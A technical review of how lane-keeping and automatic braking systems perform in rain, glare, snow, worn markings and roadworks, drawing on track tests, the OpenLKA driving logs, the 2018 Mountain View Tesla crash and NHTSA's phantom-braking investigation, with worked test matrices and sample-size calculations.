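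The best-known rain test is now five years old. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) covers four 2020 models driven at 45 miles an hour. A nozzle sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at a middle setting. In 69 percent of the 16 runs, the car crossed a lane marker:

- The Volkswagen Tiguan left the roadway in all four runs.
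- The Toyota RAV4 left it in two, but had also done so in one of its four dry runs.
- The Buick Enclave swung from side to side even when dry, and more widely in the spray.
- The Hyundai Santa Fe first ran further to the left than usual, then returned to its normal path.

In a separate test of automatic emergency braking, the spray led to collisions with a stationary dummy car in 17 percent of runs at 25 miles an hour and 33 percent at 35. Dirt and insects on the windscreen made little difference to either function.

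AAA kept the asphalt dry and used well-defined markings, so the extra failures came from water on the windscreen alone. Real rain would also lower the contrast of the lines. But the spray rate doesn't correspond to any particular rainfall, and the 69 percent figure combines results from four cars that behaved very differently.

*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) reports the US highway agency's trials of five Level 2 cars on an Ohio track, with three runs per condition in 2018 and seven in most conditions in 2019. Nozzles beside the road simulated rain for three of the cars. Two gave every lane departure warning. The third missed one warning in three runs, and in another run detected neither line. According to the summary, lane keeping declined in all the cars when rain was heavy or sustained, but the run-by-run warning results show a decline only in the third.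 The lane lines were highly reflective wet-weather tape, so the cars would probably have done worse with worn paint.

In the snow tests, one car stayed in its lane in six of seven runs with the lines fully covered and in all seven with patchy snow. A second car stayed in its lane in none of seven runs with the lines fully covered and in four of nine with patchy snow. It also crossed the line in all eight runs on the clear road, where Neumeister and Pape believe the contrast was too low for it. It reported lane lines more often when snow covered them, apparently because the edge of the snow stood out better than the paint.

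The glare tests are similarly weak evidence, because most of the cars had trouble holding the lane on the test bend even without glare. The bend had a radius of 236 metres, and the cars took it at 45 miles an hour with the sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon. Two of the three cars tested in 2018 lost the lane there without glare, and glare did not affect the third. In 2019, one car held the lane in all seven runs, and the other crossed the line in six of seven, as it had without glare. The second car did ask the driver to take over twice, which it had not done there before.

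Later official tests have not filled the gap. The *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, requires a dry track, at least 2,000 lux of daylight and no strong shadows. Testers may not drive towards or away from direct sun. They switch lane centring off because the protocol rates emergency steering. In the road-edge test, a car passes if its tyre goes no more than 0.1 metres past the edge. Testers check three randomly chosen combinations of speed and drift in the standard range and two in a harder one.

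For rain, fog, dirt and low sun, Euro NCAP accepts manufacturers' field data showing that the function remains available and its perception is not significantly degraded. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* confirms that field data from public roads often replace track tests for these conditions. In the road-edge test, weather and glare are each worth an eighth of a point out of five, so a car can score well without evidence about either.

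Some researchers have applied the test-track method to markings on real roads. Curtin-Monash Accident Research Centre (2021) staged line crossings at nine sites on a highway in Western Australia, using two cars over three days. The US highway agency also moved beyond the track in a third phase of its weather research, which used eight driving scenarios in Ohio (summarised in U.S. Department of Transportation, *Equip Automated Vehicles with Redundant Driving Automation System Components for Enhanced Safety*, 2024).

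### Ordinary roads with logged vehicle signals

Recordings from public roads include combinations of conditions that testers are unlikely to recreate on a track. Ghaderi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain*, recorded a Mobileye camera's own rating of its lane detection on 9,351 sections of two-lane rural road, in six combinations of light and weather. Low retroreflectivity, rain, darkness, narrow lanes and sharp bends all contributed to critically poor ratings. Ratings mostly rose out of the low-quality range at a retroreflectivity between 120 and 150, two to three times the US minimum. The improvement was less clear in rain and on sharp bends, where more reflective markings may not be enough.

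OpenLKA is the largest public record of where the car went, which a camera's rating doesn't show. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) describe it in *OpenLKA* as 389.1 hours of driving in 62 production models. Three drivers collected 323 of those hours around Tampa, Florida, in 19 rented models from makers including Honda, Toyota, Tesla, Ford, Kia and Hyundai. Volunteers from the comma.ai community supplied the rest, mostly from cars under human control. The Hyundai Ioniq 5 alone accounts for almost 15 percent of the total.

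The logging worked as follows:

1. The team mounted a comma.ai device with a camera in the centre of the windscreen and connected it to the network over which the car's computers exchange messages.
2. The device recorded without steering, up to 100 times a second.
3. The team decoded the messages, starting from files that enthusiasts had shared. For other models they adapted files from similar cars and checked candidate signals against the car's behaviour.
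4. Openpilot ran in the background and estimated the distance to each lane line and the curvature of the road.
5. An AI model, GPT-4o, labelled the weather, light and condition of the markings in each picture. It also saw the pictures before and after, which helped when a wiper or droplet blocked the view.

GPT-4o agreed with human labels more than 94 percent of the time on 2,000 pictures and tended to choose the more severe label when it differed. The weak point is that openpilot, the reference for the car's position, is also a camera system, so in the worst conditions it can fail at the same time as the car's own system. Wang and colleagues did find that openpilot's lane-width estimates stayed steady and that the drift it measured matched the car's sideways speed.

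In evaluating these logs, Wang and colleagues counted a deviation of more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre as significant, and a deviation of more than 0.65 metres, or any disengagement, as a critical failure. In a lane 3.35 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.725 metres of room on each side when centred, so at a deviation of 0.65 metres its side is about 7 centimetres from the line. Because every disengagement counts as critical, a well-timed handover is in the same class as a car about to leave its lane.

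A simple centring score can also underrate sensible driving. Skilled drivers in the logs moved towards the inside of a bend as they entered it and kept away from large vehicles, while most lane-keeping systems kept the car rigidly centred.

Drop-outs per distance are biased in a different way because drivers choose when to use the system. The Tampa drivers used it whenever they could, unless it caused large deviations or disengaged, so the worst stretches may be underrepresented. The count can also be low because the system failed without signaling it.

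### What happened on pale, worn and wet roads

On straight roads with clear lines, the logged cars stayed within about 0.2 metres of the lane centre. An earlier version of the OpenLKA paper describes how they performed when the lines became harder to see.

| Condition | Recorded example |
|---|---|
| White lines on white pavement | The car moved 0.4 metres right, then 0.8 metres left, as a lorry passed on the left |
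| Worn lines | The car detected neither line and strayed by up to 0.8 metres |
| Sudden heavy rain | The car moved more than 1 metre to the right, and lane keeping disengaged after about 3.5 seconds |
| Right-hand line splitting towards an exit | Openpilot's confidence in the line fell below 20 percent, and the car veered right |

On the white pavement, the car's own reading switched between no line, a faint line and a lane departure. Openpilot's confidence was also low, so the 0.8-metre figure is less certain than a track measurement would be. Black lines and white lines with black borders also sometimes caused deviations on pale pavement. The team reports that glare caused wrong detections and erratic steering but gives no distances.

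Lane keeping was worst when several problems occurred together. Cars often strayed by 0.8 metres or more, and the driver had to take over at once. These cases repeatedly involved worn lines together with poor light, bad weather or a complicated road layout.

Across the dataset, Wang and colleagues attribute more than 60 percent of disengagements to poor visibility of the lines, including faded paint and low contrast. This figure is a share of failures and doesn't measure how often a car fails on a worn line. If 30 percent of failures happened on worn lines, but worn lines also made up 30 percent of the distance driven, wear would not have raised the risk. The evaluation also compares its failures with a sample of normal driving of similar size. That comparison can show which conditions raise the risk, but it can't give a failure rate per kilometre.

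Bends add a limit that better paint won't remove. To follow a bend of radius *R* at speed *v*, a car needs a sideways acceleration of

*a* = *v*² ÷ *R* − *g* × bank angle

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the angle is in radians. At a constant speed, the rate at which the steering force has to build up as the car enters the bend is proportional to *v*³ times the change in curvature per metre. Going from 60 to 90 kilometres an hour on the same unbanked road raises the required acceleration 2.25 times and the required build-up about 3.4 times. Carmakers limit both the force and how quickly it can change, so that the system can't startle or overpower the driver.

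On average, the cars ran wider as bends tightened. The fitted line in the evaluation is

deviation in metres = 0.214 − 8.327 × curvature

with curvature in units of 1/metre. By this formula, a bend with a radius of 200 metres shifts the car by only 4 centimetres compared with a straight road. The average therefore hides the dangerous cases, such as the Ioniq 5's 1.2-metre drift. The constant of 0.214 metres is also close to the 0.25-metre limit for a significant deviation, so a small extra shift can turn normal driving into a counted failure.

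In a machine-learning model trained on the same failures, risk rose sharply once curvature reached 0.006, a radius of about 167 metres, and reliability declined above 60.7 miles an hour. Ghaderi and colleagues associated higher speeds with better detection, but the two results can both be right because detecting a lane is only part of staying in it.

### Why some cars hold the lane with incomplete detection

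A car can stay centred without detecting both lines clearly. If it detects the left line and has stored the lane width as 3.6 metres, it can aim for a point 1.8 metres to the right of that line. This would explain how the Ford Mach-E stayed centred where the lane split. Other cars estimate the position of a missing line from the stretch of road they have just passed.

In the Ohio trials, cars on the same track differed in which lines or edges they needed to stay in lane. One car needed to see both lines, another could follow one line and a seam in the road, and a third needed only one line or edge with enough contrast. In one run on patchy snow, a car stayed in its lane without recognising any lane lines.

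Remembering the lane's width also protects against false lines. In one OpenLKA example, the car detected the wrong right-hand line where two roads merged, although its confidence in both lines stayed high. The detected lane suddenly widened, and the car steered towards its new centre. If the right-hand line appears to jump outwards by 1.2 metres, the centre moves by 0.6 metres. Software that rejects sudden changes of width would keep following the left line.

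A system that can keep steering when one line is missing can also steer wrongly. It may follow a seam or snow edge out of the lane, and its remembered lane width will be wrong if the lane widens. Testers should therefore include runs with one line missing and runs in which the only visible edge is not a lane marking.

### A worked test matrix

Suppose a team wants to test three marking conditions, four kinds of light, three surfaces and three levels of road curvature. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, too many for most track budgets. The 12 below include every pair of conditions, such as half-worn paint with wet asphalt, or low sun with a sharp bend.

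| Light | Marking | Surface | Bend radius | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast day | New | Dry asphalt | Straight | Hold |
| Overcast day | Half-worn | Pale concrete | 500 m | Hold |
| Overcast day | Nearly gone | Wet asphalt | 240 m | Hold or hand over |
| Low sun ahead | New | Pale concrete | 240 m | Hold or hand over |
| Low sun ahead | Half-worn | Wet asphalt | Straight | Hold or hand over |
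| Low sun ahead | Nearly gone | Dry asphalt | 500 m | Hold or hand over |
| Tree shade | New | Wet asphalt | 500 m | Hold |
| Tree shade | Half-worn | Dry asphalt | 240 m | Hold |
| Tree shade | Nearly gone | Pale concrete | Straight | Hold or hand over |
| Night | New | Dry asphalt | 240 m | Hold |
| Night | Half-worn | Wet asphalt | Straight | Hold or hand over |
| Night | Nearly gone | Pale concrete | 500 m | Hold or hand over |

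Each run covers 500 metres at 70 kilometres an hour. "Hold" means lane keeping stays on and no tyre touches a line. "Hand over" means the system warns the driver and gives up the steering at least two seconds before a tyre would reach the line. Two seconds is a working figure, chosen because the 0.76 seconds that Nguyen and colleagues measured leaves a driver very little time. Any run fails if the car crosses a line without a warning.

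A carmaker that includes low sun in its operating conditions should have to meet "hold" in those rows too. The team should measure the contrast and retroreflectivity of each line so that "half-worn" means the same thing in the next test. To avoid the problem seen in Ohio, it should first drive each bend with new lines, on dry asphalt under an overcast sky. If the car fails there, the team can't attribute a failure in low sun to the sun.

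Twelve rows can't cover every combination of three or four conditions, so the team should add any that have proved dangerous in road logs, such as nearly invisible lines on pale concrete in low sun.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a car fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence, that chance must be 5 percent or less:

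*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For small failure rates this is about 3 ÷ *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |

The team must decide before testing starts whether to allow one failure. If it adds runs only after a failure in the first set, the confidence level is no longer 95 percent.

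By this standard, the published trials are too small to show that a car is reliable. Three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 percent, and seven rule out only those above 35 percent. Trials of this size can still identify a car that fails nearly every time, as the Tiguan did in the spray.

Ruling out a 5 percent failure rate in every row of the matrix takes 59 clean runs for each of the 12 rows, or 708 in total, compared with 6,372 for all 108 combinations. The 59 runs in a row cover 29.5 kilometres, so they only rule out failures more frequent than about one every 10 kilometres in that condition.

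The same rule works for distance. To show that a car has fewer than one drop-out per 1,000 kilometres in a given condition, testers need to drive it about 3,000 kilometres in that condition without one. The first 130 hours of OpenLKA covered about 7,000 kilometres. At the same average speed, the full dataset would cover about 21,000 kilometres, or roughly 340 per car model across all conditions. That distance is enough to reveal kinds of failure, but too short to prove that any one model rarely fails on wet, worn lines.

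Comparing two conditions takes even more runs. If a car fails on 10 percent of runs with perfect paint and 20 percent with worn paint, a team needs about 200 runs on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

All these figures assume independent runs. Ten runs on one afternoon share the same sun, windscreen and patch of paint, so the team learns less from them than from ten runs on different days. A common correction multiplies the required number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per session and *r* is the correlation between runs in the same session. With 10 runs per session and a correlation of 0.2, the team needs about 165 runs instead of 59. Spreading the runs over more days, sites and cars reduces this number.

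## Handling construction zones and misleading lines

Worn paint tends to lower a camera's confidence, which gives the system some warning that it is losing the line. In roadworks, the camera often clearly detects a line left over from a lane that no longer exists. A confidence threshold can't catch this error because the line is really there. Good contrast can even make the error more likely if the old line stands out more than the new one.

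### How a clear line misleads

Road crews remove old lines by grinding them off or blasting them with high-pressure water (hydroblasting). Both methods can leave what engineers call a ghost line, a strip with a different texture from the pavement around it. The strip may be almost invisible under cloud but can shine like paint in low sun or rain.

Where old and temporary lines are both visible, the old line may look more like a normal lane line because it is longer and straighter. This is most dangerous where the lane shifts sideways. If a temporary lane moves 3.6 metres to the left over 110 metres of road, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about four seconds. A car that follows the old line straight ahead drifts across the new lane at 0.9 metres a second, twice the average drift in the track tests by Nguyen and colleagues. If it starts with 0.725 metres of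 room on each side, it crosses the new line after 0.8 seconds.

Cones and barriers can also close a lane whose paint is intact. Drivers know to follow the cones instead of the paint, but software that relies only on paint will steer toward the cones. On fresh asphalt with no lines, the cones may be the only boundary.

Merges and exits set a similar trap on permanent roads, because one of the lane's lines fades or stops while another leads away. Wang and colleagues found that lane keeping struggled in such places. Pike and colleagues let a Ford, a Tesla and a Toyota steer themselves past ramps, turning bays and splits around Minneapolis, and most of the unwanted movements happened at ramps and turning bays. Other places caused trouble too:

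- At an interchange on Interstate 494, the Ford followed a broken line onto the left-hand roadway by day and at night. The Tesla did so only at night.
- On Interstate 94, a broken line crossed the lane beside MnROAD, the state's pavement test site. By day, the Tesla and the Toyota followed the edge line towards barriers instead of crossing the broken line.
- On Highway 55, dotted guide lines for traffic turning out of a side street crossed the lane. By day, the Tesla jerked and its driver switched the system off, and the Ford's system cancelled itself. The Toyota lost track of the lane lines at the intersection but did not react to the guide lines.

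The cars generally would not cross well-kept lines into a gore, the paved triangle between a road and its exit. But once a car is inside, its system can steer between the gore's two lines as if they marked a lane.

### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X steered itself into a gore in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

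The Tesla was heading south on US Highway 101, in the second lane from the left, with Autopilot controlling steering and speed. The lane to its left was an exit to State Route 85. A 630-foot gore with no stripes inside it separated the two lanes and ended at a crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier. The line between the gore and the Tesla's lane was worn and faded along the first half of the gore. The gore's left-hand line was easier to see.

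| Seconds before impact | Distance to the cushion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 to 6.9 | 938 to 654 feet | The Tesla followed another car at 64 to 66 mph, with cruise control set to 75 |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | Autopilot steered left towards the gore and detected no force from the driver's hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 | 375 feet | The Tesla was roughly centred in the gore, no longer detected a car ahead, and began to accelerate from 61.9 mph |
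| 0 | 0 | The Tesla hit the cushion at 70.8 mph |

The car gave no collision warning, automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered away. Tesla had not designed the braking system to recognise a crash cushion. Federal tests at the time used only vehicles as targets, at speeds up to 45 mph.

Investigators could not establish exactly why the car steered left. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its lane line, had picked up the stronger line on the far side of the gore, or both. The sun was also 6 degrees left of the camera's direction of view and about 26 degrees above the horizon. Investigators judged the glare minor for a person but could not determine its effect on the camera. The worn line therefore probably contributed, but the evidence does not single it out as the cause.

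The driver was sober and knew the road well. Based on the car's logs, Autopilot appears to have steered left near the same gore on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the steering within two seconds. After the second incident he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". On the day of the crash, a game was open on his phone, with data traffic consistent with online play. Autopilot allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel in those driving conditions, and it gave no alert in the 15 minutes before the crash.

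The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of system limitations, and the driver's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to distraction, probably by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. Ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. Another car had crushed the crash cushion 11 days earlier, which made the driver's injuries more severe. He would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

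The board made nine new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to add roadside hardware to its collision avoidance tests, to examine whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, and to require driver monitoring that met a new performance standard. It asked SAE International to help develop that standard. Four recommendations dealt with phone use while driving. The board also again asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and to detect inattentive drivers more effectively.

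None of the nine recommendations was for better paint. The board concluded that the lack of stripes in the gore probably did not contribute to the crash, and Tesla had said that stripes would not have changed what its software did. But crews had repaired this cushion more than twice as often as any other at a left-hand exit in the district, which suggests that the split confused human drivers too. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* describes a similar crash in September 2017, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lane divider in nearby Hayward.

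In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects an unusual lane line. The board could not say whether Tesla's software changes would have prevented the crash.

### Trials of clearer markings

Several US states have tried orange temporary lines, which drivers can tell apart from old white ones. *Orange Work Zone Pavement Marking Midwest Field Test* (2018) compared the two colours on two bridge projects in Wisconsin. Drivers' speeds and positions were very similar with both, though surveys and interviews showed a preference for orange where lanes shifted. Caltrans, California's transportation department, reports that collision rates at a large interchange project in Milwaukee were roughly equal with orange and white lines, even though the orange sections had more lane shifts. The orange lines also faded and did not hold their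 glass beads well.

Lammers-Staats, Staats and Agent (2021) report in *Evaluation of Orange Pavement Striping* that, in a Kentucky trial, crashes increased with orange lines but seemed less severe, and wet-weather and night-time crashes fell. Traffic and road layout can also change crash counts, so the colour may not explain these results. In the early trials that *Orange Work Zone Pavement Markings* (2017) reviews, orange materials cost considerably more than white ones.

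These results are about human drivers. For cameras, the trade association ATSSA (2023) suggests only that orange markings could make a lane shift easier to recognise. Orange paint usually reflects less light than white, so it has less contrast with the pavement. It will help a camera only if the software uses colour and gives orange lines priority over white ones.

Better removal of old markings deals with ghost lines directly. Hurwitz, Jashami and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Residual Lane Markings*, filmed traffic at five sites in Oregon and showed driving videos to 40 people. In all weather and light, participants looked at hydroblasted lines more often than at ground-off lines. Ground-off lines may therefore mislead drivers less, but where people look is only indirect evidence of what a camera detects. Traffic Technology Today's *Highways England aiming to solve the problem of ghost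 road markings* describes trials of five removal systems in England, held partly because removal can damage the road surface.

Pike and colleagues expect 6-inch lines to help cameras where old and new markings are both visible, but they did not test this in roadworks. They have better evidence for dotted lines that continue a lane's edge across the opening of an exit. Their test car held its position significantly better at exits with these lines. The lines gave no significant benefit at left-turn bays, where many of the gaps were short and straight. Since December 2023 the US national standard has required dotted lines across exit ramps.

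### Telling the car about roadworks in advance

A car can receive data about roadworks through a digital feed before its camera detects the first cone. The Federal Highway Administration's *Work Zone Management for Light Vehicles Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) describes sending this data to automated vehicles so that they can plan their path early. US road agencies can publish closures in a shared format, the Work Zone Data Exchange.

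A work-zone data feed could let a Level 2 car slow down or alert its driver in good time. It is less useful for choosing between two lines a metre apart, because that requires the car's accurate position and an up-to-date lane layout. If a crew moves the cones and nobody updates the feed, the car receives wrong information from a second source, with no indication that it is wrong. The feed also would not have helped in Mountain View, where the misleading line was part of the permanent road.

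### Reading cones, barriers and traffic

Software can also use cones, barriers and kerbs to try to find the edge of the usable road. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) found in *ROADWork Dataset* that general-purpose vision models performed poorly in roadworks. Training the models on roadworks images raised their average precision at detecting cones, signs and similar objects by 26.2 points.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *WorkDrive* that models detected cones and barriers but still planned their path from familiar cues. The team trained a model on written explanations that linked the objects in each scene to the driver's choice, which cut the average path error by 9.0 percent. Rewarding the model when its stated manoeuvre matched its predicted path cut the error by another 3.0 percent. The path consists of points in the image, so these percentages do not measure how many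 metres closer a car would be to the right path.

Hand-written rules for joining cones into a boundary can fail too. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could join cones on opposite sides of a lane, making an open lane look blocked, which could cause false braking in a car. The paper's own network predicts painted lines and work-zone boundaries separately. It was tested on 211 simulated routes, with a driving score that runs to 100 and falls when the car crashes or leaves a route unfinished. The network averaged 63.0 with a camera and 64.4 with a camera and lidar, compared with 59.3 for the better of two existing models.

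Camera-based systems can also use other traffic to find the lane, but not dependably. In 2018, Autopilot could use the vehicle ahead as well as the lane lines, yet in Mountain View the Tesla steered out of its lane while the car ahead stayed in it.

### What production cars do in roadworks

The most direct evidence comes from a trial for Minnesota's transportation department. SRF Consulting's *Steering the Future* describes a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota Corolla, a Hyundai Elantra and a Volvo lorry driving through simulated roadworks at MnROAD. The layouts included lane shifts, temporary lines, and old lines that the team had removed or masked. The lane-keeping systems in all four vehicles mostly continued to steer and switched off only briefly. SRF Consulting's *Lane-Keeping System Evaluation in MnDOT Work Zones* reports that the team also drove through live roadworks around Minneapolis and St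 Paul.

SRF Consulting reports no failure counts, so its favourable conclusion is hard to compare with other tests. Even a momentary drop-out can be serious, because in the lane shift described above the car crosses the line in less than a second.

On this evidence, lane keeping in production cars usually stays on through roadworks and sometimes switches off. SRF Consulting reports no vehicle slowing down or warning its driver because it had recognised roadworks. Tesla's manual tells drivers not to use Autosteer in construction zones, but in 2020 the NTSB found that drivers could activate Autopilot wherever it detected lane markings. A car that recognises roadworks could at least slow down and alert the driver before it reaches conflicting lines. When it should hand over the steering is a separate design question.

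### Judging one work zone

A road agency or carmaker can check a particular work zone as follows, with a driver who keeps both hands on the wheel:

1. On a plan of the site, mark the line or row of cones that should bound the lane on each side. Mark every old line that is still visible.
2. Drive through at the posted speed by day, at night and in rain, using at least two makes of car. Add a run into low sun. Minnesota's call for bids for its trial, listed on BidNet Direct, required tests to account for glare in different directions and at different times of day.
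3. For every second, record whether the car detected both lines, only the left, only the right, or neither. *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data* uses these categories on Indiana interstates and leaves out periods when the turn signal is on.
4. Compare the car's path on video with the plan, and record which line it followed. Without this step, a wrong line counts as a successful detection.
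5. Repeat the drives whenever the crew changes the layout.

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Several makes follow the same wrong line | The road: remove the old line or extend the correct one |
| Cars follow a ghost line only in rain or low sun | The road: treat the scar, then retest in the same conditions |
| One make follows a wrong line and the others do not | The system |
| A car steers towards cones that close a painted lane | The system, and also the paint if the closure will last |
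| A car leaves its lane without a warning | The system, whatever the state of the road |
| A car loses the line and hands over in good time | Neither |

If a wrong line leads towards a barrier, the road should be fixed before the software, because a software fix can take weeks to reach every car. In the nine days before the Mountain View crash, Tesla tried 13 times to send the car an update meant to improve its recognition of faded lines, but every attempt failed because of a poor connection.

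## Tracing braking with no obstacle to its cause

False braking is the opposite of the error in Mountain View, where a Tesla failed to brake for a crash cushion. Braking caused by a shadow, an oncoming lorry, a steel plate in the road or a software fault can feel the same to the driver, so an investigator has to look for the cause in the car's records and on the road.

### Which function slowed the car

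An investigator should first find out whether adaptive cruise control or AEB slowed the car. In a Tesla, AEB is accompanied by audible and visual collision warnings, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing summary of a four-year investigation by its Office of Defects Investigation. A sudden slowdown without a warning therefore points to cruise control.

The category on a complaint form is much weaker evidence. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11467841* and *NHTSA Complaint #11457020* both appear under AEB, but the drivers describe braking with cruise control on. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11450616* appears under cruise control, but its driver describes an alert and rapid braking "in preparation for a forward collision". The alert suggests AEB, although a collision warning could have sounded while cruise control did the braking.

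The car's log can settle this if it still holds the event. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter to Honda, contains the most detailed public list of what to ask for. Together with the agency's letters to Tesla, it suggests this procedure:

1. Find the stored braking event closest to the incident in date and mileage, and check that it matches the driver's account.
2. Identify the system that commanded the braking. If none did, cruise control may have dropped out. In an electric car, regenerative braking then slows the car, which can feel like a brake application.
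3. Find the object that the software detected, and compare it with the video. If there was no object, look for a wrong speed limit or an automatic slowdown for a bend.
4. Note the speed before and after, the duration and the peak deceleration.
5. Record the place, the traffic and any overpass, steel plate, cones or debris. The Honda letter does not ask about light, so add the weather and the sun's position, which follows from the time and place.
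6. Drive the same stretch again, in the same direction and with the same software version.

| When the braking recurs | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| At one place, by day and night | A fixed structure, metal in the road or wrong map data |
| At one place, only in sun at a similar hour | A shadow or glare |
| At many places, when lorries approach | The estimated position of oncoming traffic |
| On many roads after one software update | The update |
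| In one car but not in identical ones | Sensor alignment, dirt or damage |

The time of day matters because it affects where shadows fall. The edge of a bridge 6 metres up casts its shadow about 10 metres away when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, but only 3.5 metres away when the sun is at 60 degrees.

Results from only a few repeat drives can also be misleading. Suppose a car brakes on three of ten sunny passes and on none of ten cloudy ones. If the sun made no difference, all three braking events would fall on sunny passes about 11 percent of the time. If there were six braking events instead of three, the chance that all of them fell on sunny passes would be about 0.5 percent.

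The manufacturer can run a more direct test by replaying the recorded images through the same software, first unchanged and then with the shadow removed. If the braking command disappears in the second replay, the shadow caused it. Outsiders rarely have the software or the recording needed for this test.

### How a camera can report an obstacle in an empty lane

A single camera does not measure distance directly, so the software has to infer it. On a flat road it can use the point where an object touches the ground:

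distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle below the horizon)

If a camera is mounted 1.4 metres above the road, an object whose base appears 1 degree below the horizon is 80 metres away. Neural networks also use an object's apparent size and its movement from one image to the next. This reduces the errors described here but does not eliminate them.

From far away, a flat shadow fills the same part of the image as an upright object. A bridge shadow that starts 60 metres ahead and is 10 metres long takes up as much height in the image as an object 20 centimetres tall. It also approaches at the car's own speed, as a stationary object would. At 20 metres, the same shadow matches an object 47 centimetres tall, whereas a real object's estimated height would stay the same. But at 30 metres a second, the car takes 1.3 seconds to cover those 40 metres, and software that waits that long to distinguish a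 shadow from an object has much less room to stop for a real obstacle. A network may also associate dark bands with vehicles, because the road under a car is usually in shade.

An overpass itself can also cause false braking. If the road descends towards the bridge at 4 percent, a car 125 metres before the bottom of the slope is 5 metres above that point, about level with the underside of the bridge. The bridge then appears straight ahead, and the software has to detect that the road passes below it.

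A crest can make a vehicle beyond it seem closer than it is. If the road falls away at 2 percent beyond the crest, a car 80 metres ahead is 1.6 metres lower, and the flat-road formula puts it only 37 metres away. A bump that tilts the camera upwards briefly causes a similar error, so the vehicle ahead can seem to be approaching fast.

Heat shimmer is a less likely cause of hard braking. Hot air above the asphalt bends light from the sky into the camera, which creates a bright, wavering patch on the road and distorts distant vehicles. This happens only at angles of roughly half a degree or less to the road, so the patch is at least 160 metres from a camera mounted 1.4 metres up. It also recedes as the car advances. Shimmer could still disturb the software's estimate of a distant vehicle's speed.

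Oncoming traffic can cause false braking when the software places a real vehicle in the wrong lane. Where traffic drives on the right, a lorry 60 metres away in the opposite lane of a right-hand bend can be straight ahead of the camera if the bend has a radius of 500 metres. If both vehicles are travelling at 60 miles an hour, they are 1.1 seconds apart. The software has to work out the lane's path to rule out the lorry, so worn centre lines should make this error more likely. The error can also happen on straight roads. In The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022), one owner describes slowing from 50 miles an hour to a near-stop on a straight road, apparently because of a large truck.

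NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla how it had tested for metal bridges, changes in pitch, oncoming traffic, shadow patterns and horizon glare. These questions are not evidence that any of those conditions caused a particular event.

### Where radar helps and where it fails

Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, and shadows do not affect it. But many car radars cannot reliably distinguish an object on the road from one above it. From 150 metres away, the underside of an overpass is less than 2 degrees above a radar mounted half a metre from the ground. Steel plates, expansion joints and metal bridge decks can also return strong echoes. All of these close on the radar at the car's own speed, as a stopped car would. Engineers can program the system to discard such echoes, but the car may then miss stopped vehicles.

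Phil Koopman, a researcher in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post that other companies cross-check different types of sensor, which Tesla cannot do with cameras alone. Cross-checking works best when the sensors' errors are independent. If a camera falsely detects an obstacle in one of 10,000 scenes and a radar in one of 1,000, independent errors would coincide in one of 10 million. Errors at an overpass are not independent, because the same bridge casts a shadow that the camera can mistake for an obstacle and reflects the radar beam from nearly the same distance.

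### The investigation of Tesla, 2022 to 2026

Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021) reports that Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar in May 2021. Complaints to NHTSA about sudden slowing began to climb in November. On 16 February 2022, the agency opened investigation PE22002 into the 2021 and 2022 model years of both cars. NHTSA's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2022), estimated that 416,000 cars were involved. The figure was 695,000 when the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026.

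By then NHTSA had received 1,182 reports from owners, and Tesla had reported 25,731 incidents. Excluding duplicates, the total was 25,900. NHTSA lists 3,547 distinct vehicles. If those cars account for all the incidents, each had about seven on average, and they make up only 0.5 percent of the cars under investigation. Repeated incidents in the same car would be consistent with the early complaints, many of which described several events in one drive.

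Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles an hour in 1 to 3 seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. The agency identified no crashes or injuries.

NHTSA narrowed its definition of the problem over time. Its 2022 and 2024 letters included unnecessary emergency braking, but the closing summary covers only slowdowns under cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving and treats automatic emergency braking (AEB) as separate. The complaint about an alert and rapid braking, number 11450616, was among those the agency listed when it opened the case, so some early reports may be about AEB.

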